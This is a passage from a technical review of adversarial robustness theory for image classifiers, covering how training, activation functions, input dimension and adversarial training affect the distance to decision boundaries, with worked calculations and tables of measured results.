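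Melamed and colleagues trained three-layer networks on points from a 28-dimensional sphere inside a 784-dimensional space, and on MNIST digits projected onto 32 principal components. They divided the first layer's starting weights by various factors and attacked 200 points. Smaller starting weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for attacks at right angles to the data's subspace and for attacks free to move in any direction, but hardly changed it for attacks confined to the subspace. Small starting weights thus reduce the vulnerability inherited from the random start, but not whatever vulnerability training creates.

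Real images probably lie near curved surfaces rather than in a linear subspace. A curved surface with few dimensions can still span the whole input space, so training may change the network's weights in every direction. Melamed and colleagues pose this case as an open problem.

### When gradient flow finds a robust network

The averaging networks are fragile even though the data allows a robust classifier. Min and Vidal proved that gradient flow can find a robust classifier for clustered data if the network uses a polynomial ReLU, which raises the ReLU's output to a power s. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) summarise the result as certified robustness to perturbations of constant size.

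A calculation with orthonormal cluster means suggests why the activation matters. Suppose that one label has K clusters and that a unit with weight vector w outputs σ(w·x)^s/‖w‖^(s−1), where the division keeps the output proportional to the length of w.

- With one unit per cluster, each unit needs |a|‖w‖ = 1 to output 1 at its own mean, for a total of K.
- With a single unit that points along the average of the K means, the cosine with each mean is 1/√K. The unit needs |a|‖w‖ = K^(s/2).

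For the ReLU, s = 1, and averaging requires smaller weights than using a separate unit for each cluster (√K instead of K). For s above 2, separate units require smaller weights, so minimising the weights favours them.

Separate units also make the network robust when s is 2 or more. A perturbation can still affect many units of the other label, but raising small inputs to the power s makes each effect tiny, so the smallest successful perturbation moves straight towards one cluster of the other label. The boundary is then at distance 1/√2 from each mean, halfway to the nearest cluster of the other label. With the ReLU and no biases, the boundary is only 1/√(K + 1) from each mean even with separate units, if the other label also has K clusters. The calculation compares possible end points of training but doesn't prove that gradient flow reaches them, and proving that is the harder part of Min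 and Vidal's result.

The negative and positive theorems assume much the same data, with well-separated and nearly orthogonal clusters. They differ in the activation, which determines whether keeping the weights small leads the network to average the clusters or keep them apart. Averaging does no harm if each label has only one cluster. With k = 2 clusters, the perturbation in Frei and colleagues' theorem has length of order √d, the same order as for a robust network.

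Smorodinsky and colleagues study a network with a one-dimensional input and two hidden ReLU units, trained on two points, −1 and 1, with opposite labels. If gradient flow reaches a loss below 0.5 with both points classified correctly, the decision boundary in the limit is at 0. It is then at distance 1 from each training point, which is the largest possible margin. Gradient descent with small steps has the same limit but approaches it extremely slowly.

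1. Each unit eventually responds to one training point only. From then on, every step changes its weight and bias by equal amounts.
2. The boundary is at (b₂ − b₁)/(w₁ − w₂). The numerator tends to a constant that depends on the starting weights and is almost never zero.
3. The denominator grows only like ln t, where t is the number of steps, because the updates shrink exponentially as the outputs grow. The boundary's distance from 0 therefore shrinks like 1/ln t.

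Halving the error requires squaring the number of steps. If the constant in step 2 is 0.5, the number of steps needed to bring the boundary within 0.01 of the middle is about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, divided by the step size. Smorodinsky and colleagues call this prohibitively slow. The slow rate matters less for robustness, because by the same estimate the number of steps needed to reach a distance of 0.9 out of a possible 1 is only about 150 divided by the step size. It is a greater concern for theorems that describe only the limit, including the negative ones, because a network trained for a realistic time may still be far from that limit.

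### Attacks that preserve the true label

For a linear classifier, one can calculate how training affects attacks that preserve the correct label. In *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026) take a true weight vector w* and a learned vector w. They call an attack consistent if it changes the sign of w·x but leaves the true score w*·x unchanged. This is stricter than preserving the label, so their results understate the number of inputs open to label-preserving attacks.

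A consistent ℓ2 perturbation must be orthogonal to w*, so the adversary can use only w⊥, the component of w orthogonal to w*. A consistent attack of length r exists if and only if r‖w⊥‖₂ ≥ |w·x|. For other norms, the distance from w to the line spanned by w*, measured in the dual norm (ℓ1 for ℓ∞ attacks), replaces ‖w⊥‖₂.

If x has independent standard normal coordinates, labels are given by the sign of w*·x, and θ is the angle between w and w*, then the share of inputs vulnerable to a consistent attack of length r is 2Φ(r sin θ) − 1. The test error is θ/π, so accuracy alone determines θ and therefore the distribution of distances to the nearest consistent adversarial example.

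| Test error | Median distance, consistent attack | Relative to √d, d = 3,072 | Relative to √d, d = 150,528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (w at a right angle to w*) | 0.67 | 1.2% | 0.17% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 3.9% | 0.56% |
| 5% | 4.3 | 7.8% | 1.1% |
| 1% | 21 | 39% | 5.5% |

Without the restriction, the median is 0.67 in every row, as it is for any linear classifier whose boundary passes through the origin. But most of the shortest attacks on an accurate classifier also change the true score, and for inputs close to the boundary they change the true label too. Genuine errors become harder to cause as w approaches w*.

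Vilucchio and colleagues also derive exact limits for the error under attack, including for adversarially trained classifiers, when the dimension, the number of features and the number of training examples grow in fixed proportion. In that regime, θ normally tends to a positive constant because the number of examples per dimension stays fixed. The relative distance of a consistent attack then shrinks like 1/√d even after training. They also find that adding parameters can make a classifier more or less vulnerable, depending on the error measured and on how many parameters the classifier already has.

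### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how many parameters a network needs in order to fit its data smoothly. Their answer covers any training method. Suppose that

- the inputs have norm about 1 and come from a distribution with an isoperimetric property like that of the sphere, or from a mixture of not too many such distributions,
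- the labels contain noise that the inputs don't determine,
- f belongs to a family with p parameters of bounded size, and depends on them in a Lipschitz way,
- f fits the N training labels more closely than the noise level.

Then a counting argument over functions shows that, with high probability over the data, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant of f is at least of order √(Nd/p), up to logarithmic factors.

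1. Fix a function with Lipschitz constant L. By isoperimetry, its values at random inputs mostly lie within about L/√d of their mean.
2. To fit the noise, these values must correlate with N independent noise terms. For a function that varies so little, the probability of this is at most about exp(−Nd/L²), up to constants in the exponent.
3. To a fixed precision, p parameters describe about exp(p) functions, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. By a union bound, none of them fits the noise unless Nd/L² is at most of order p.

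For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, Nd ≈ 154 million. If we ignore constants and logarithms, a network with 10 million parameters that fits noisy labels must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 4. The bound falls to 1 at about 154 million parameters.

This bound on smoothness doesn't bound how many inputs have adversarial examples nearby, because the function may be steepest far from the data. Smorodinsky and colleagues give a one-dimensional example, a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at 0. Its Lipschitz constant is infinite, yet both training points are as far from the boundary as they can be.

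Training may not find a smooth fit even when the network has enough parameters for one. Frei and colleagues point out that their theorem holds at every width, so in their setting gradient flow still ends at a fragile network when there are far more parameters than the law requires.

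## Measured adversarial distances in trained networks

After their experiments with random weights, De Palma and colleagues trained the same residual architecture on two binary tasks and attacked it again. The first task was to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. The second was to separate CIFAR-10 images of aeroplanes, birds, deer, frogs and ships from those of cars, cats, dogs, horses and trucks.

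### The same architecture before and after training

The trained networks correctly labelled 99.4% of MNIST test images and 82.5% of CIFAR-10 test images. De Palma and colleagues attacked 250 trained networks on 20 images each, using training images, test images and images with random pixel values. They used the same ℓ1 attacks as on random networks and counted an attack as successful if it changed the label the network gave the image.

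On MNIST, the median adversarial distance for real digits was about the same as in untrained networks, but it fell for random images. On CIFAR-10, it fell by a factor of about three for both real and random images.

De Palma and colleagues offer several explanations. MNIST digits share a black background and fill the image similarly, which may make it easier for a network to keep them away from its boundaries. The CIFAR-10 networks overfitted, with 98.8% accuracy on training images, so they may have relied on noise-like signals that a small perturbation can alter. Gradient descent may also produce less robust networks than Bayesian training, which their guarantee also covers. No experiment distinguished between these explanations, but the last one applies equally to both tasks, so it cannot explain the difference between them.

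Attacks give only upper estimates of the adversarial distance, so the ratio of distances before and after training compares two overestimates. If training makes the boundary harder to search, the true distances fell by more than the measured ones, and the true MNIST distances could have decreased even though the measured ones did not change. Such errors can be large. Shafahi and colleagues list many defences that seemed to work until someone designed a better attack, including a group from one conference in 2018.

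For random networks, the probability that a boundary lies within distance r of an input is guaranteed to be at most a constant multiple of r. De Palma and colleagues therefore expected the share of images with an adversarial example within r to rise in proportion to r. For random images, a straight line fitted to the lowest quarter of the distances matched all but the highest percentiles. The distances for real images also followed a nearly straight line, except at both ends. Few real images were very close to a boundary, probably because the networks labelled most of them with high confidence.

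This pattern is only weak evidence that the theory carries over to trained networks, because the share rises linearly at small distances whenever the distances have a positive, smooth density near zero. For the random linear classifier, the straight line is 2% too high at the 25th percentile and 8% too high at the median.

### Gradients and enlarged digits

A small perturbation of ℓ∞ size ε can raise the training loss by about ε times the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *First-Order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, prove that for many standard architectures this norm grows like √d at the start of training, where d is the input dimension. Going from 28 × 28 to 224 × 224 grey images multiplies d by 64 and the effect of a given ε by eight. In their experiments, the dependence on dimension persisted after both ordinary and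 robust training, but stronger regularisation weakened it.

The gradient of the loss does not measure distance to the decision boundary. With the logistic loss, the gradient becomes tiny when the network is very confident, even if the boundary is close.

Shafahi and colleagues measured robustness on enlarged MNIST digits, which have more pixels but no extra content. With ordinary training, networks for the enlarged digits were far easier to fool than networks for the originals. With adversarial training, they were harder to fool. The curve of error against ℓ2 perturbation size was twice as wide for 56 × 56 digits as for 28 × 28 ones, and twice as wide again for 112 × 112. The norm of the image also doubles at each step, so the distance relative to that norm stayed the same.

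Enlarging the digits need not harm robustness, because a classifier can average each block of copied pixels and then treat the result as an original digit. Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. One reason may be that the network's weights stay partly random, which Melamed and colleagues proved happens in directions absent from the data. Enlarged digits never vary within a block, so for b = 2 the data lack at least 2,352 of the 3,136 input directions. But the theorem doesn't cover convolutional layers, which Shafahi and colleagues' networks had.

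They also ran the opposite comparison, changing the content while keeping the dimension almost fixed. A 56 × 56 digit has 3,136 coordinates and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, and both data sets have ten classes. The CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool than the digit networks, with or without adversarial training. When they varied the dimension and kept the content fixed, the effect depended on the training method.

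Shafahi and colleagues suspect that their adversarially trained digit networks are close to the fundamental limit, because the networks' error rises abruptly at a critical perturbation size, as the isoperimetric bound predicts. But training against perturbations of a chosen size could also cause this rise. Later estimates of how concentrated MNIST is also put the limit much lower.

### Photographs at four resolutions

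To vary the dimension of more realistic images, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues scaled photographs down to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels, so d ranged from 12,288 to 480,000. They used three data sets:

- VegSeed, with 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed
- Food-30, with 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes
- ResynthDB, with 17,411 synthetic images to be sorted by which of ten image generators made them.

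For each data set and resolution, they trained four architectures in four ways: with no defence, with adversarial training, with JPEG compression of the input and with input denoising, for a total of 192 networks. They then used an ℓ2 gradient attack with small steps to search for the smallest successful perturbation of each correctly labelled image. Their main measure is the mean squared change per coordinate that is enough for the attack to succeed on 90% of these images.

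From the lowest resolution to the highest, this number fell about 15-fold on VegSeed, 6-fold on Food-30 and more than 20-fold on ResynthDB for the most robust network at each resolution. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to construct as the dimension rises.

The ℓ2 length of a perturbation is the square root of the product of d and its mean squared change. Since d rises 39-fold, the mean squared change would fall 39-fold if the ℓ2 distance stayed constant, as it does in a random network. The table converts the results for single architectures into ℓ2 lengths. Its first row gives the prediction for a random linear classifier if the root mean square of the pixel values is 0.5.

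| Network and data | Mean squared change, 64 × 64 | Mean squared change, 400 × 400 | Fall | ℓ2 length, 64 × 64 | ℓ2 length, 400 × 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifier | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 39-fold | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-50, Food-30 | 1.35 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ | 8-fold | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| EfficientNet, Food-30 | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.45 × 10⁻⁷ | 14-fold | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| MobileNet, Food-30 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.49 × 10⁻⁷ | 28-fold | 0.39 | 0.46 |
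| ResNet-50, ResynthDB | 6.93 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.26 × 10⁻⁸ | 132-fold | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| EfficientNet, ResynthDB | 6.36 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.58 × 10⁻⁷ | 8-fold | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| MobileNet, ResynthDB | 7.50 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.12 × 10⁻⁸ | 92-fold | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-50 with adversarial training, Food-30 | 3.16 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.68 × 10⁻⁵ | 6-fold | 1.97 | 5.22 |

Without a defence, the lengths stay between 0.16 and 0.91 while d grows 39-fold. The theory predicts lengths of this order of magnitude for random weights, but these networks started from weights trained on ImageNet and were then trained further. In four of the six undefended cases the length grew with resolution, so the relative distance shrank more slowly than 1/√d. It shrank faster in the other two, both on ResynthDB, where the task probably depends on fine texture that low resolution removes.

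The perturbations are tiny in absolute terms. For the undefended ResNet-50 on 400 × 400 Food-30 images, the typical change to a pixel is about a third of one step on the usual 0–255 scale, so rounding to whole steps would undo the change in most pixels.

The study cannot fully separate dimension from content, because higher resolution adds both pixels and detail. The size of the network's input may not fully explain the trend, however. The fourth architecture, built on the image encoder CLIP, resizes every image to a fixed 224 × 224, but its mean squared change on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold without a defence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the trend comes from geometry and the distribution of images or from the architecture of the networks.

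Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also ran targeted attacks, which must produce a particular wrong label. For the most robust Food-30 networks, these attacks needed a mean squared change 3.6 times as large as untargeted attacks at 64 × 64 and 2.6 times as large at 400 × 400, averaged over target labels. They prove that, for classes with bounded density on the cube, requiring a particular label adds at most a fixed ℓ2 length to the bound, and they consider the falling ratio consistent with this. But the measured extra length rose from about 1.7 to 3.2 between these resolutions, and their measurements indicate that photographs violate the density assumption.

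### Inputs that a network assigns confidently to a class

All CIFAR-10 classifiers have 3,072 input coordinates, yet some are much more robust than others. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose that what matters is the dimension of the network's perceptual manifold for each class, which is the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9. They argue that if this set extends in nearly every direction, any image will be close to it.

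To sample the set, they start from an image of uniform random noise and follow the gradient that raises the class probability until it passes 0.9. They then estimate the dimension of up to a million samples in two ways.

- **Participation ratio.** This is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ are the variances of the samples along their principal components. It is 1 if all the variance lies in one direction and 3,072 if the variance is equal in every direction.
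- **Two nearest neighbours.** In a set of dimension k, a sample's second-nearest neighbour is more than t times as far away as its nearest with probability t^(−k). For t = 1.1, that is 15% in 20 dimensions and practically zero in 500. With too few samples, this method underestimates the dimension.

| Set of CIFAR-10 inputs | Participation ratio | Two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | About 10 | About 20 |
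| Confident inputs, standard network | About 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Confident inputs, most robust networks | About 250 | About 150 |

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, both estimates fell unevenly as robustness rose. A network that resisted attack on 43% of test images had participation ratios between 1,397 for dogs and 3,016 for frogs. One that resisted attack on 71% had ratios of 80 for deer, 133 for dogs and 140 for horses, and its samples from those classes were recognisable as animals. Nearly all the samples from other networks and classes looked like noise. ImageNet networks showed the same trend. A standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs of a class.

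The correlation is clear, but the dimension may be as much a result of short adversarial distances as a cause of them. A million samples of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in 3,072 dimensions and 131,000 in 150,528. The standard networks' values are almost what the starting noise alone would give. If a tiny step is enough to reach a class, the samples keep the spread of the noise, so the participation ratio partly measures how far the search moved them.

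Salvatore and colleagues treat that distance as a separate prediction. They find that the squared distance from noise to the set falls from about 600 towards zero as the dimension rises. However, the agreement is less surprising than it looks, because the samples come from the same kind of search. Salvatore and colleagues also find that distances from photographs closely track distances from noise.

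The set has dimension 3,072 for every network whose probabilities vary continuously, because any input close enough to a member is also a member. The estimates are useful for describing how unevenly the samples spread, but they do not count the directions in which an adversary can move.

Their geometric model also doesn't explain why the measured distances are so small. For a randomly placed ellipsoid in 3,072 dimensions, the squared distance from a random point falls from about 500 to about 50 as the ellipsoid gains dimensions, so the smallest distance is about 7. Standard networks fail under perturbations of length only 1.7, which is the length produced by changing every pixel by 8/255.

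### Robust accuracy after adversarial training

Robust accuracy is the share of test images for which a network gives the correct label at every point within a given distance of the image. For CIFAR-10, researchers usually allow an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255. The RobustBench leaderboard estimates robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed collection of strong attacks. This gives an upper estimate because the attacks can miss adversarial examples.

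Salvatore and colleagues (March 2026) give leaderboard values of 0% for a standard network and 43.21%, 60.04% and 71.07% for three robust ones. The 71.07% belongs to a 2023 network by Peng and colleagues and may not be the current record, since the comparison also includes a network from 2024. The strongest methods extend adversarial training, for example by adding synthetic images from diffusion models to the training set.

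A random linear classifier with two labels would do far worse. For CIFAR-10-sized images whose pixel values have a root mean square of 0.5, the median ℓ∞ distance to its decision boundary is about 2/255. Only about 0.6% of weight draws produce a classifier that assigns the same label to every point within 8/255 of a given image.

This doesn't contradict the theorems about random networks, because their probabilities are over independent random weights. Adversarial training searches for weights that resist attack, and these can all belong to the small fraction of draws that the theorems allow as exceptions. Even weights that fit the ordinary labels are very rare, since random weights produce an average two-class labelling of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images with probability 2^(−50,000). Every network in so small a set could be robust, even if a theorem's failure probability were 1% or one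 in a trillion.

The isoperimetric bounds do apply to trained networks, but they don't cap robust accuracy near 71% either. The half-space estimate for CIFAR-10 suggests that concentration alone need not raise the error under this attack above about 6%, whereas Peng and colleagues' network has an error of 29%.
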